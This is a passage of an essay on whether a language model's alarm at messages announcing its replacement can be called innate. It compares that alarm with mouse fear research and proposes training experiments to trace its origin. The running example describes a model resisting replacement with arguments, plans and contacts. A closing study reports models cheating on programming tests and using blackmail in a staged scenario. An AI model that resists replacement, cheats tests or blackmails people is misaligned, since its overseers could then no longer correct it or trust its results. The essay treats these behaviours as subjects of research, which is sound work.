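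But other things besides genes pass the same test. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg determines sex, and some parents build nests of rotting vegetation that keep their eggs within a suitable range. Selection shaped that behaviour too, so a warm nest carries information about sex in the strong sense, and the young inherit the nest. Yet a turtle's sex is a standard example of a trait determined by the environment. The account also fits inherited diseases poorly. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder that damages the brain unless the patient keeps to a special diet. Most people would call it innate, but natural selection did not favour it.

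The mice are easy to classify because the information that cat smell means danger came from their ancestors, while the information about the tone came from their own bad experience. In the model's case, the information that replacement is bad for whoever is replaced came from human writing and reached the weights through training. The model's alarm is innate in Lorenz's or Shea's sense only if training resembles natural selection closely enough to give a disposition a function, which is a separate question.

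### The case against the word

Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, argues that no definition will work, because the everyday idea behind the word is "irretrievably confused". He traces it to folk essentialism, the widespread assumption that each kind of living thing has an inner nature that makes its members what they are. This assumption leads people to treat several properties as linked, though biology gives no reason to link them. Griffiths would rather use a new, neutral term for each property.

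He and his colleagues later tested part of this with questionnaires about birdsong. They varied whether a song was fixed (the bird develops it whatever it hears), typical of the species, or useful to the bird. People without scientific training called a song innate if it was fixed, even when it was neither typical nor useful. Typicality also made them more likely to call it innate, and usefulness did too, but less. When Joshua Knobe and Samuels put the same questions to scientists, the answers followed the same pattern. The sample of scientists was small, and some may have known more about birdsong than others. In another version, half the descriptions said the birds "learned" their song and the other half described the same process in terms of the nervous system. The wording made no difference to the answers, although on Samuels's theory it should have.

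Mameli and Bateson examined twenty-six definitions of "innate". Some, such as "genetically influenced", cover every trait, and some, such as "genetically determined", cover none. Others rely on terms that are just as unclear. They judged eight to be scientifically useful, but a trait can meet some of these and fail others. A rat's grooming behaviour meets all eight, and the belief that the Earth is round meets none. A baby's smile meets most of them, but experience later changes it a great deal, so it fails the definition that requires a trait to stay the same once it has developed. The osprey's fishing is typical of its species and an adaptation, but it fails that same definition and any that excludes products of mechanisms that evolved to respond to the environment.

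They leave open that the word could be useful. If a survey showed that most traits have either nearly all of the eight properties or nearly none, "innate" could name the traits with nearly all of them, despite a few exceptions. No one has done the survey, and its result might differ between domains, with a clear division for insect behaviour and none for human thought. Until someone does it, they recommend naming the particular property one means. Fiona Cowie is less worried about the confusion, since vague concepts sometimes lead to good research, and she thinks this one has done so in the study of language.

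In a released language model, a trait can be fixed and typical even though it was learned. The alarm is fixed because the model's weights no longer change, and typical because every copy has the same weights. Going by the birdsong answers, many people would call such a trait innate. Fixity and typicality are at least some evidence that a mouse's reaction does not depend on learning, but in a model they result from how the company stores and copies a file.

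| "Innate" means | Mouse and cat smell | Mouse and tone | Model and replacement message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified by genes | Innate, loosely speaking | Not innate | Not innate, as there are no genes |
| Not acquired by a psychological process (Samuels) | Innate | Not innate | Not innate, if training is learning |
| Canalized (Ariew) | Innate with respect to meeting cats | Not innate | Depends on which changes in training it survives |
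| Adapted through natural selection (Lorenz) | Innate | Not innate | Not innate, unless training counts as selection |
| Reliant on inherited information (Shea) | Innate | Not innate | Not innate, unless a model can inherit |

All five accounts agree about the two mice, which may be why neuroscientists can talk about innate triggers without settling on a definition. Their reasoning about the model differs. Only the first account excludes machines by definition. Lorenz's and Shea's exclude them if "selection" has to mean the natural selection of living things, but nothing in the idea of inherited information requires that. Samuels's could apply to a machine if someone specified what normal development is for a machine, and Ariew's applies without changes.

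### Learned since when?

Learning is a change from some earlier state, so whether a disposition is unlearned depends on which state we start from. If all training counts as learning, the model learned its alarm, but a language model has at least four plausible starting points.

One possible starting point for deciding what is innate is the moment before pretraining, when the weights are random. No message alarms the network then, so by this standard the model has learned its alarm, its grammar, its politeness and everything else that distinguishes one trained model from another. This is correct, but it applies equally to all of the model's dispositions, so we learn nothing about any particular one.

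The end of pretraining is more informative, because the answer could go either way. The pretrained network may already tend to continue such messages with protest and pleading, as people and fictional robots do in its training text. The alarm would then be unlearned relative to post-training. Or the alarm may appear only during reinforcement learning. A reward function that scores finished tasks gives nothing for an interrupted one, so a model could learn to resist interruption. In a middle case, both stages contribute. A pretrained network has no settled role, so a message about replacing "the assistant" is no more about the network than about any other character in a story. Post-training might give it that role, and its existing tendency to write alarmed replies for threatened characters might then attach to the role. This would resemble the laboratory monkeys' readiness to fear snakes,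 which became a fear after only a little experience.

A customer who buys access to the assistant may prefer to count whatever it has at release as innate. On that view, everything the company did before release is part of making the model, so the model's alarm is innate.

Finally, one can start at the beginning of a conversation. The weights are the same in every conversation, so only the user's text is new. Suppose a user explains early on that a blue ticket in the queue means the company will switch the assistant off that night. Twenty messages later a blue ticket arrives and the alarm follows. Relative to the start of the conversation, the blue ticket is a learned trigger, because it causes alarm through its association with being switched off, and the plain replacement message is an innate one. This is almost exactly LeDoux's distinction, although the model got the association from a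 sentence and the mouse got it from a shock.

For the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, a mental capacity is innate to the extent that it is richer than the information that brought it out, so the degree of innateness depends on the starting point. Starting from random weights, the alarm is hardly innate, because the information that brings it out is trillions of words, far richer than the alarm itself. Starting from the beginning of a conversation, the same disposition is highly innate, because one short message may bring out arguments, a plan and a list of people to contact.

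The same is true of mice in principle. If a researcher began counting on the morning of the test, the day after the tone and the shock, the mouse's freezing would be unlearned too, since it would need no further experience. Nobody describes it that way, because everyone assumes an earlier starting point. But psychologists do sometimes choose a later one. At about four years old, children come to understand their language's kinship words all at once, although kinship systems vary greatly. Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic argue that claims of innateness about such changes concern what is in the child's mind before the child has a particular kind of experience. Such claims are compatible with the child having learned a great deal in earlier years.

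### Birth, conception and copying

Birth is a poor dividing line between innate and learned traits in animals, because learning begins earlier. Mallard ducklings call while still in the egg, and hearing their own calls makes them better at recognising their mother's call after they hatch, even though hers sounds quite different. Human babies also learn before birth.

Conception is better. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, define a trait as innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and for animals that reproduce sexually the origin is conception. Those factors include the genome and also the rest of the cell. The definition requires some way to measure a cause's contribution, and they use the difference that the cause makes. Let T be the trait, I the factors inside the organism at its origin and E its environment. The contribution of I is

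T(I, E) − T(I*, E)

where I* stands for some other set of original factors, chosen for comparison. Suppose that a man is 2 metres tall and would have been 1.8 metres tall on the same diet with his friend's original factors. Relative to that friend, his own factors contributed 0.2 metres. A comparison with a different friend would give a different number, and so might the same comparison on a different diet. The contributions of nature and diet don't have to add up to his height. Northcott and Piccinini accept all this, because it holds for causes in general. "Smoking is a stronger cause of lung cancer than air pollution" is also relative to some comparison, and it is still useful to know.

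The formula can be applied to the model if T is the share of replacement messages that set off its alarm. In an invented example, that share is 60 per cent. The same post-training applied to a different company's pretrained network gives 10 per cent, so the pretrained weights contribute 50 points. Different post-training applied to the original network gives 45 per cent, so post-training contributes 15. The starting point could instead be the random weights, compared with another random set. If the two finished models behave much alike, the original factors contribute close to nothing, even though the model and its history are unchanged.

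There are good reasons to choose conception as the mouse's starting point. A new individual begins there, nothing before it could learn on that individual's behalf, and the choice suits every mouse equally well. But it is open to dispute whether conception is less arbitrary than any of the machine's starting points. *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), an entry in the same encyclopedia, points out that empiricists, who trace all knowledge to experience, could have claimed evolution for their side by treating it as a kind of learning by the species. If learning by the species counts, the mouse's reaction to cats comes from its ancestors' experience.

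Giving a network its random weights resembles conception in some ways, since the network begins there and has learned nothing yet. The comparison fails because, for a language model, it is not clear what to count as an individual. A company can make a dozen assistants from one pretrained network, and each can hold a million conversations at once. If the individual is the network, it began with the random weights, but if it is the assistant, it began in post-training. Northcott and Piccinini say that innateness is a useful concept only where it is useful to speak of individuals.

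They apply the same definition to organisms without sex. A bacterium originates when its parent divides. It can also pick up genes from other bacteria during its life, and such a gene is acquired. If the bacterium then divides, the two new cells contain the gene from their origin, so it is innate in them. Copying a trained network is similar. An engineer can load the finished weights into new hardware, and the copy will react with alarm to a replacement message without having processed any training text. This ordinary file transfer does for a machine what Fodor's imaginary Latin pill would do for a person. On a strict reading, the same alarm is learned in the original and innate in the copy.

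That result looks absurd if "innate" describes the alarm itself, but it is more acceptable if the word only describes how the alarm relates to a chosen starting point. Piccinini thinks the distinction between innate and acquired traits is useful because it shows where and when to intervene. A company that wants to remove the alarm needs to know whether post-training produced it or whether it was there before. A user who has upset the assistant needs to know whether the conversation caused it.

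A critic could reply that if every disposition is innate from some starting point, calling one innate tells us very little. Mameli and Bateson make a similar complaint about canalization. For animals, Elizabeth O'Neill proposes stating the factor each time. The cowbird's song, for example, is innate with respect to hearing males but not with respect to the responses of females. Likewise, the model's alarm might be unlearned since the end of pretraining, with respect to the rewards in post-training. This answers the critic, but the word "innate" adds nothing once the starting point and the factor are stated. For models, it seems best to drop the bare word and say which stage one is counting from.

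### An old debate in machines

Nativists and empiricists have argued for centuries about how much of the mind is innate. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that both sides need some innate equipment, because something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks do not. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The two sides disagree about what that equipment is like, not whether it exists. Empiricists think it consists of a few general systems that can learn about anything, while nativists think it also includes many special ones, such as systems for language or faces.

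Robert Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, applies this version of the debate to machines. He calls a system nativist if its initial state has features specific to some domain, and empiricist if its initial state has only general ones. He then separates the question of whether nativism is the only way to build an AI with human-level abilities from the question of whether it is the most practical way, which people often confuse.

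Long thinks the answer to the first question is clearly no. The usual argument for yes borrows from Noam Chomsky, who held that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from that alone, and must therefore be born with some knowledge of it. Long objects that AI systems often have far more data than a child. He also thinks evolution provides a compelling argument against nativism, presumably because it produced human minds without anyone building in knowledge at the outset. On the practical question, he sees a trade-off between writing useful machinery into a system and letting the system evolve or learn it. But he thinks the record favours learning, and cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that researchers who encode their own knowledge keep losing to general methods with more data and computing power.

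Long's framing avoids much of the trouble with the word "innate", since one can examine an initial state without a theory of innateness. It still depends on which state counts as initial. A network with random weights is clearly empiricist. After pretraining, the same network contains a great deal about particular domains, so if that counts as the initial state, the assistant is strongly nativist. A survival circuit is a domain-specific feature, so by Long's definition a model that had one in its initial state would be nativist in that respect. The methods that he thinks have won leave such features out.

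In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Cameron Buckner instead takes the success of these models as support for a moderate empiricism, one with more resources than the kind critics usually attack. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) considers the opposite claim, that the models vindicate nativism because engineers had to build biases into them before they would work, and argues that whether this is a problem for empiricists depends on the kind of empiricism they hold. Margolis and Laurence would presumably agree, since on their view a built-in bias is a problem for empiricism only if it is specific to a domain.

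Daniel Grimmer tries to make the dispute one that experiments could settle. He compares an ordinary training run to a lifetime and adds a simulated evolution across many lifetimes, which favours fast learning to represent the danger of dying in childhood. Nobody writes in knowledge by hand, so the method respects Sutton's lesson, and the simulated evolution determines whether the result looks more nativist or more empiricist. Such a network would also have a less arbitrary starting point than an ordinary language model, because earlier generations would have shaped the state in which each lifetime begins. A response already present at that point would be unlearned in much the same sense as a mouse's reaction to its first cat.

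## How can one show that a trigger was not learned?

To test whether an animal needs some experience to develop a response, researchers can rear it without that experience and see whether the response still appears. Konrad Lorenz promoted this method, called a deprivation experiment, usually by rearing animals in isolation. If a mouse that has never met a cat still avoids the smell of one, it didn't learn to do so from meeting a cat. A missing response is harder to interpret, because the animal may have needed to learn it, or the unusual upbringing may have damaged its senses or health. Such damage is an unlikely explanation for Cook and Mineka's laboratory-reared monkeys, which ignored toy snakes at first but soon learned to fear them.

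Papes and colleagues note that inbred laboratory mice have lived apart from other species for hundreds of generations, so the mice that avoided cat, snake and rat smells could not have learned to do so from their own experience or from their mothers.

### The shadow overhead

A mouse can detect a hawk in time only by seeing it. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a nest in one corner and a screen covering most of the ceiling. After a mouse had spent ten minutes under a plain grey screen, a black disc appeared directly above it. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, then stayed that size for another quarter of a second. This sequence repeated fifteen times, with half-second pauses.

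Most of the ten mice in the main test ran to the nest. Three set off within 250 milliseconds, before the disc reached its full size. The mice that did not run froze, often until the display ended.

Any sudden event might make a mouse run, so Yilmaz and Meister showed other mice a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank (so that dark edges moved inwards) and a disc that darkened without growing. None of these made a mouse run within a second, though a few mice wandered off to the nest later. The black disc also failed when it grew under the floor instead of overhead, or at a tenth of the speed. In the comparison of discs, mice saw the growing black disc last, which should have weakened their response if anything, but they still reacted to it most. A second laboratory has since found much the same. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*,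 mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials with a growing disc overhead, typically after less than half a second. With the disc on a screen at the side, they escaped in 36 of 68 trials and took almost two seconds.

The response is specific and appears the first time a mouse sees the display. However, the mice were eight to twelve weeks old and had grown up in ordinary cages with the lights on for half the day. A keeper's hand comes from above and looks larger as it approaches, so the mice may have seen something like the disc before. Upbringing also seems to matter. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and the mice housed at Harvard always ran and never froze, while the mice at Caltech did both. Yilmaz and Meister suspected the housing and published only the Caltech data for consistency. Nobody knows which difference between the two buildings was responsible.

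### A week in the dark

Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, first tested mice of different ages that had never seen the growing disc. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes open, 11 of 12 mice did not escape, although several froze or made a sudden dash that did not end in the shelter. The mice escaped in response to about 18 per cent of the discs at 21 days, 66 per cent at 28 days and roughly half at later ages.

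The jump came in the fourth week, so Narushima and colleagues kept litters and their mothers in closed boxes from day 21 to day 28, some with a normal cycle of light and dark and others with no light. Afterwards, mice from the lit boxes escaped in 54 per cent of trials, while mice from the dark boxes escaped in 22 per cent, about the same as mice a week younger. Freezing was more common in mice from the dark boxes, at about 30 per cent compared with 7.5 per cent in mice from the lit ones.

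Dark-reared mice still escaped in only 23 per cent of trials after seven more days on an open shelf in normal light. But dark-reared mice that had already been tested on day 28, with a few discs on a screen, escaped in about 40 per cent of trials when retested on day 35. Their freezing stayed as high as before. Narushima and colleagues conclude that escaping from a looming shadow is not an entirely "innate" behaviour, because it needs experience to develop.

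That conclusion is right about escape, but it may be too strong for the trigger. The dark-reared mice escaped, froze or made sudden dashes in about 73 per cent of trials, and the others did so in about 75 per cent. So the shadow alarmed both groups about equally often, but the dark-reared mice responded differently. LeDoux treats a survival circuit's trigger and its response as separate, and here the trigger seems to need less experience than the choice between running and freezing.

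The mice in this experiment could see for about a week before the dark began, so the experiment does not show what a mouse with no visual experience would do. Raising mice in total darkness from birth would not settle this either, because that weakens connections in the visual system. A mouse that ignored the disc might do so because it sees badly.

### What exactly sets it off?

Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, removed a compound from the stimulus instead of changing how the animals were raised. They had isolated the compound, 2-phenylethylamine, from bobcat urine and measured it in the urine of 38 species. Its concentration exceeded 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivores and in none of the 19 other mammals.

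They then put a sample in one corner of a square arena and recorded where twelve rats spent the next ten minutes. With plain water, the rats spent 27 per cent of the time in that quarter of the arena, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. With lion urine the figure was 5 per cent, and with 2-phenylethylamine alone it was 8 per cent. Benzylamine, a very similar chemical, had no effect.

In a further test, Ferrero and colleagues treated diluted lion urine with an enzyme that destroys 2-phenylethylamine. The rats no longer avoided it to a statistically significant degree. When the researchers put the compound back, the avoidance returned in full, so the enzyme had not spoiled the urine in some other way. Removing and then restoring a suspected trigger is a stronger test than removal alone, and the method also suits machines well.

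This kind of experiment identifies the trigger, but only the animal's history can show whether it was learned. Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a rodent that responds to a chemical common to most carnivores could avoid a predator that neither it nor its ancestors had ever met. The innate trigger would then cover more dangers than the ones that selected for it.

Avoidance alone is weak evidence of a response to predators. According to *Avoidance and contextual learning induced by a kairomone*, mice avoid some intense smells whether or not the smells mean anything to them, including a common odorant that laboratories often use as a neutral control. Papes and colleagues found that mice avoid naphthalene, which they describe as generally aversive, but without the low, stretched posture that cat odour produces. An experimenter who recorded only distance would class naphthalene and cat odour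 together. It is safer to measure several parts of the response, such as posture and stress hormones, and check that they occur together.

### Isolated from what?

Daniel Lehrman's 1953 critique of Lorenz contains the best-known objection to deprivation experiments. He argued that an isolated animal is isolated only from particular things. It still has its own body and is exposed to temperature, gravity and whatever it can hear or touch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his wider view was that influences from inside and outside the animal interact in many ways during development, and that no single pattern of interaction distinguishes evolved behaviour.

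Gilbert Gottlieb's work on mallard ducklings shows that isolation can miss a relevant experience. A duckling hatched in an incubator, without ever hearing its mother, still approaches a mallard's call rather than a chicken's, so by the usual standard the preference is unlearned. But when Gottlieb kept embryos apart from one another and stopped them from calling inside the egg, the hatched ducklings no longer reliably preferred the mallard. They had needed to hear their own voices, which isolation from the mother does not prevent.

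Lorenz accepted that some learning happens in the egg, but he could say that the animal has an "innate schoolmarm", something built in that does the teaching. *How not to identify innate behaviors* tests this reply with an imaginary chick that learns to peck at red seeds from red spots on the inside of its shell. If the spots form only when the temperature outside the egg stays within certain limits, the chick learns from something built into the egg, but only because the temperature was right. It is unclear whether a deprivation experiment could separate the influence of the egg from that of the temperature.

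A learned trigger can also be mistaken for an innate one, because an animal may learn what not to fear. Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen pulled a cardboard silhouette over young birds. It had a short projection at one end and a long one at the other, so it looked like a hawk when moved one way and a goose when moved the other. The birds were more alarmed by the hawk shape, and for a time this was a textbook case of an innate trigger. Later experimenters varied how often birds saw each shape and found that the birds reacted more to whichever they had seen less. Outdoors, geese pass over often and hawks seldom, so a bird can come to fear hawks more than geese by getting used to geese, without any bad experience of a hawk. An experiment that withheld only hawks would not have detected this.

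Deprivation experiments are still useful. Each one shows whether a particular experience was necessary, which is enough if the claim is only about that experience. For example, Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, call fear innate when it does not depend on having been harmed by the threat or on learning that the threat is dangerous. By that definition, the dark-reared mice are not evidence against an innate fear of shadows. They needed light, and some of them needed to see a few discs on a screen, but no disc ever hurt them. Narushima and colleagues call escape "not entirely innate", which is also consistent with the data, because they have all experience in mind.

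The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo worried in 1921 that researchers who call a behaviour instinctive stop looking for its causes. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he called instinct theory "finished psychology".

Examining the brain might avoid the difficulties of rearing, but it has not yet provided a way to tell whether a trigger was learned. Khalil, Faress and colleagues (2023), in *Subcortico-amygdala pathway processes innate and learned threats*, compared the growing disc with a tone that they had paired with a foot shock. When they disabled the pathway from the lateral thalamus to the amygdala, mice froze less in response to both. Propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and its relatives, weakened the response to the disc but not to the tone. The two responses therefore differ, but a researcher who found that an unknown stimulus activated the pathway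 could not infer from this whether the trigger was learned. Whether a response fades does not distinguish them either, because mice quickly got used to the disc when it kept appearing, just as they stop freezing at a tone that no longer predicts a shock.

### The same test on a neural network

Lehrman's question is easier to answer for a machine. Engineers can keep every training document, restart training from exactly the same weights with one thing changed, and copy the network. Testing an animal changes it, so *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses* distinguishes between mice that are new to the looming disc on the first day and the same mice, now "experienced", on the second. A network with fixed weights is as naive after a test as before it, provided that each test starts a new conversation.

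Take again the language model that reacts with alarm to a message about its own replacement. The behaviour of the untrained network is no help here, so researchers would have to look inside it with a probe. This is a small classifier that they train to tell, from the network's internal numbers, whether a message is a threat or a harmless notice. A successful probe is easy to misread. The internal numbers of a random network still reflect which words came in, and the probe may have learned to sort messages by those words. It needs a control, such as a probe trained in the same way on arbitrary labels. Even a good result would show that the untrained network keeps the information, which is far from showing that it responds to it. (Structure in untrained networks has a larger part to play in the question of whether architecture can be innate.)

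Engineers usually save copies of the weights at intervals during training. They can find out when the alarm begins by giving the message to each copy, much as Narushima and colleagues tested mice of different ages. The result is easier to interpret than in mice, because a network's weights change only through training, whereas a mouse grows while it gains experience, and either might explain why it begins to escape in its fourth week. But knowing when the alarm appeared is not enough to know what caused it. If it appeared a third of the way through pretraining, the text processed just then may have taught the model the alarm, or may only have completed something that earlier text had prepared. To distinguish these possibilities, one can take the copy saved just before the alarm appeared and continue its training several times, using different text each time.

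The closest match to rearing a mouse in the dark is to retrain the network without the relevant text. Lehrman's objection applies fully here, because somebody has to decide which text is relevant. Removing stories about computers that resist being switched off would leave obituaries, letters from dismissed workers and novels in which characters beg for their lives, from which the network could still learn alarm. If the filter removed those too, the network might understand too little about people to make sense of the message. Its lack of alarm would then not show that the response is normally learned, just as the calm of a mouse that cannot see would not show that its fear is learned.

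Filters also miss some documents. Suppose the collection holds a million documents in which someone dreads an ending, and the filter catches 99 per cent of them, leaving ten thousand. If a model trained on the filtered collection shows no alarm, the removed text was probably necessary for the alarm. If the model still shows alarm, the cause could be a built-in tendency, the ten thousand documents or some other text that nobody thought to filter.

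Developers already filter pretraining text to keep knowledge about dangerous biology out of their models. This is easier than filtering out dread of being replaced, because instructions for growing a virus occur in a limited set of documents that share a vocabulary. Such dread has no vocabulary of its own, so a filter would probably separate it from other text much less cleanly. Even the biology filter removes only facts. The model can still read, so a user can restore much of what was withheld by pasting the missing passage into a conversation.

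Two more runs make such an experiment more convincing. In one, engineers remove the same amount of text at random, to check that a smaller collection does not have the same effect. In the other, they put the relevant text back, as Ferrero and colleagues did with their compound. If the alarm disappears when the relevant text is removed and returns when it is restored, and the random removal does nothing, the text is the likely cause. Large pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat for every hypothesis, so researchers would have to use small models, which may never develop the alarm.

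Engineers can also keep the text the same and change the random starting weights. If twenty networks with different starting weights all develop the alarm, it does not depend on one particular set of weights, and so resembles what Ariew calls a canalized trait. This does not show that the alarm is unlearned, since all twenty networks had the same architecture and processed the same text. It would be more telling if only some of them developed the alarm, because the text would then not be enough by itself. Something in the starting weights, or in chance events during training such as the order of the documents, would have made the difference.

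Another approach is to train the response away and measure how quickly it returns. Engineers reward the model for calm answers until it no longer shows alarm at being replaced, then train it on text in which characters fear replacement and count how many examples it takes to bring the alarm back. If it takes fifty examples, and a network that never had the alarm needs fifty thousand, the calm training suppressed the response without erasing it. A fast return does not show that the response is innate, because an old, well-learned habit would return just as fast. The test measures how much of the response remained, while comparing saved copies of the model can show how it arose.

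The test to run depends on the chosen starting point. For example, comparing the alarm before and after post-training treats the pretrained network as the starting point.

### Unlearned and useless

A response can pass a test for being unlearned and still not be what anyone means by an innate trigger. Language models provide a clear case. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers choose this vocabulary before pretraining, often by counting which strings of letters are common in some collection of text. If they then train the model on a somewhat different collection, a string may be in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in training. This happened to some usernames from an internet forum.

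Training has barely adjusted the weights that represent such a token to reflect its use. When asked to repeat one, certain models sometimes produced an unrelated word, an evasive reply or an insult. Nobody had trained them to do this, and they had almost no exposure to the token, so the definition in LeDoux's table fits surprisingly well.

The token has none of the other features of an innate trigger. It does not signal a danger or an opportunity, and the reply does not address one. The reply is odd because a trained network receives an input that training never prepared it for, much as an intense but meaningless smell can drive a mouse into a corner. The response is therefore unlearned only in a weak sense, since most of the weights that produce it are thoroughly trained.

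Barely trained tokens are therefore a useful control. Any test for innate triggers should also be run on them, and if they pass, the test is detecting unfamiliar input. Their effects should differ from those of a real trigger in two ways. The odd reply should change with the starting weights, because the token's representation is mostly left over from them. The reply should also not fit the situation. A survival circuit that detected danger would make a model respond in related ways across many settings, such as by stopping its task, warning someone or asking for help, while a barely trained token might produce an insult in one setting and a misspelt word in the next.

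### An agent and an approaching shadow

One could run the whole protocol on a simulated agent small enough to train hundreds of times. Suppose the agent moves about a floor with scattered food and one shelter. It sees what is above it as a grid of brightness values, and a small neural network turns these into movements. The reward function gives one point for each piece of food and subtracts ten when something strikes the agent from above.

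The researchers train four groups of twenty agents, each group in a different world. The agents within a group have different starting weights. In the hawk world, dark patches appear overhead, grow and end in a strike. In the empty world, nothing ever appears overhead. In the harmless world, dark patches grow and then vanish. In the lamp world, growing bright patches end in a strike, and dark ones never appear.

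After training, the researchers fix the weights and show each agent a growing dark patch and, separately, a growing bright one. They record whether the agent stops or runs for the shelter. At least four explanations could account for an agent hiding from a dark patch, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Hawk world | Empty world | Harmless world | Lamp world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
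| Agents learn it from strikes | Hides from dark | Hides from neither | Hides from neither | Hides from bright |
| Agents hide from growing dark patches without learning | Hides from dark | Hides from dark | Hides from dark, perhaps less with time | Hides from both |
| Agents hide from anything unfamiliar | Hides from both | Hides from both | Hides from bright | Hides from both |
| Agents are prepared to learn about dark patches | Hides from dark after few strikes | Hides from neither | Hides from neither | Hides from bright after many strikes |

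The hawk world is the most natural one to build, but it barely separates the explanations, since under all of them an agent that has suffered strikes from dark patches will hide from dark patches. The empty world is the deprivation experiment. If agents there hid from dark patches but not from bright ones, that would be good evidence of an unlearned trigger. If they hid from both, familiarity would be the likelier explanation, and the harmless world would confirm it, as with the hawk and the goose. Only the lamp world can reveal preparedness, and only if the researchers record how many strikes the agents need before they hide. It serves the same purpose as the artificial flowers in Cook and Mineka's experiments.

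An ordinary agent with random starting weights would almost certainly fit the row for learning from strikes. But the predictions hold only if the agent tells dark from bright, and after the hawk world it may well hide from any growing patch. Researchers could easily mistake this for fear of the unfamiliar. They can check by showing the agent a patch that is just as new but does not grow, as Yilmaz and Meister did.

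An agent could also seem prepared for a trivial reason, such as how its inputs are encoded. Suppose the programmers encode black as 0 and white as 1. The usual training step doesn't change the weights attached to an input of 0, so the agent may learn about dark patches more slowly than bright ones and seem prepared to fear lamps. Swapping the two values and repeating the experiment would expose this.

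The agent may still learn the trigger in the empty world. If rocks on the floor also grow in its view just before it bumps into them, and it loses points for each bump, it could learn that things that grow in its view are harmful and apply this to things in the sky. The rocks would then play the same role as the duckling's own voice. A fifth group that never meets rocks would test this, but researchers could only add that group if they had thought of the rocks.

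Finally, the researchers can put agents from the hawk world into the harmless world until they stop hiding, and then let one patch strike. Suppose these agents hide again after three strikes, while agents from the empty world need two hundred to start hiding. The first group had already learned to hide in the hawk world, but someone who received them once they were calm, without their training record, might mistake the quick return of hiding for preparedness.

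## Does pretraining do for a model what evolution does for an animal?

The simulated agents that were calm when they left the hawk world, but quick to hide again, had a history that shaped what they learned next. A language model has a far longer history when it enters post-training, because it has already processed trillions of words. Most of an animal's comparable history belongs to its ancestors. If pretraining prepares a model for later training as evolution prepares an animal for life, then whatever already sets off a response at the end of pretraining could serve as an innate trigger.

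### A "crappy evolution"

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared pretraining to evolution in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had asked why a machine should not work everything out from scratch, as a young animal appears to. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built in the ability.

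Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it knowledge and some intelligence. Karpathy called this "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, he had tried to build an agent without this pretraining that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward, and without rewards it had nothing to learn from. Engineers now build such agents on top of a language model.

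Patel objected that evolution and pretraining pass on different things. Evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA (in fact less than one, since the genome's three billion letters are of only four kinds). That is too little to describe every synapse, so a brain has to grow and then learn. Evolution therefore supplies a way of learning and leaves the individual to acquire most of its knowledge during its lifetime, whereas pretrained weights already contain a great deal of knowledge.

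Karpathy conceded part of this. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things: it gives the network knowledge, and it develops small internal circuits that let the network, for example, continue a pattern that first appeared in the current conversation. The circuits are closer to what Patel thinks evolution provides. Karpathy would gladly remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too heavily.

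Patel's contrast is too sharp for innate triggers. A mouse that avoids a protein from rat urine at the first sniff has inherited something very like the knowledge that this protein means danger. A few receptors and their connections can store that, and even a small genome has room for some such items. So evolution passes on both a way of learning and a short list of ready-made responses. Pretraining also provides both, but its list is enormous. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, stores only about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text. Over 15 trillion tokens, that still comes to some 130 gigabytes, more than a hundred times what the genome can hold. Unless engineers compress the weights into a small artificial genome, the weights have room for a response to nearly anything that people often write about.

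*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training and running an agent, and training to what an animal learns in its lifetime. The engineers take the place of evolution. Pretraining would then be like early learning, and nothing the model gets from it would be inherited. This fits the essay's example, an agent that learns to play Pac-Man, because that agent goes through only one kind of training. A language model goes through very different kinds, and the first, pretraining, might still work like inheritance. If it does, what the model gets from pretraining should survive post-training and be hard to change.

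### Emotion concepts before and after post-training

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such survivals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write twelve one-paragraph stories on each of a hundred topics, each about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions forbade the word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did and said.

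They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, which are the numbers its units pass on, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged the activations over all the stories about fear and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting list of numbers is the "emotion vector" for fear. They also removed from every vector whatever varied in conversations without emotional content.

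The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user mentions having taken a painkiller for a sore back. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, the activity of the vectors changed too. The vectors also affect behaviour. When the researchers artificially added the desperation vector, the model was more likely to cheat on programming tests and to use blackmail in a staged scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything.

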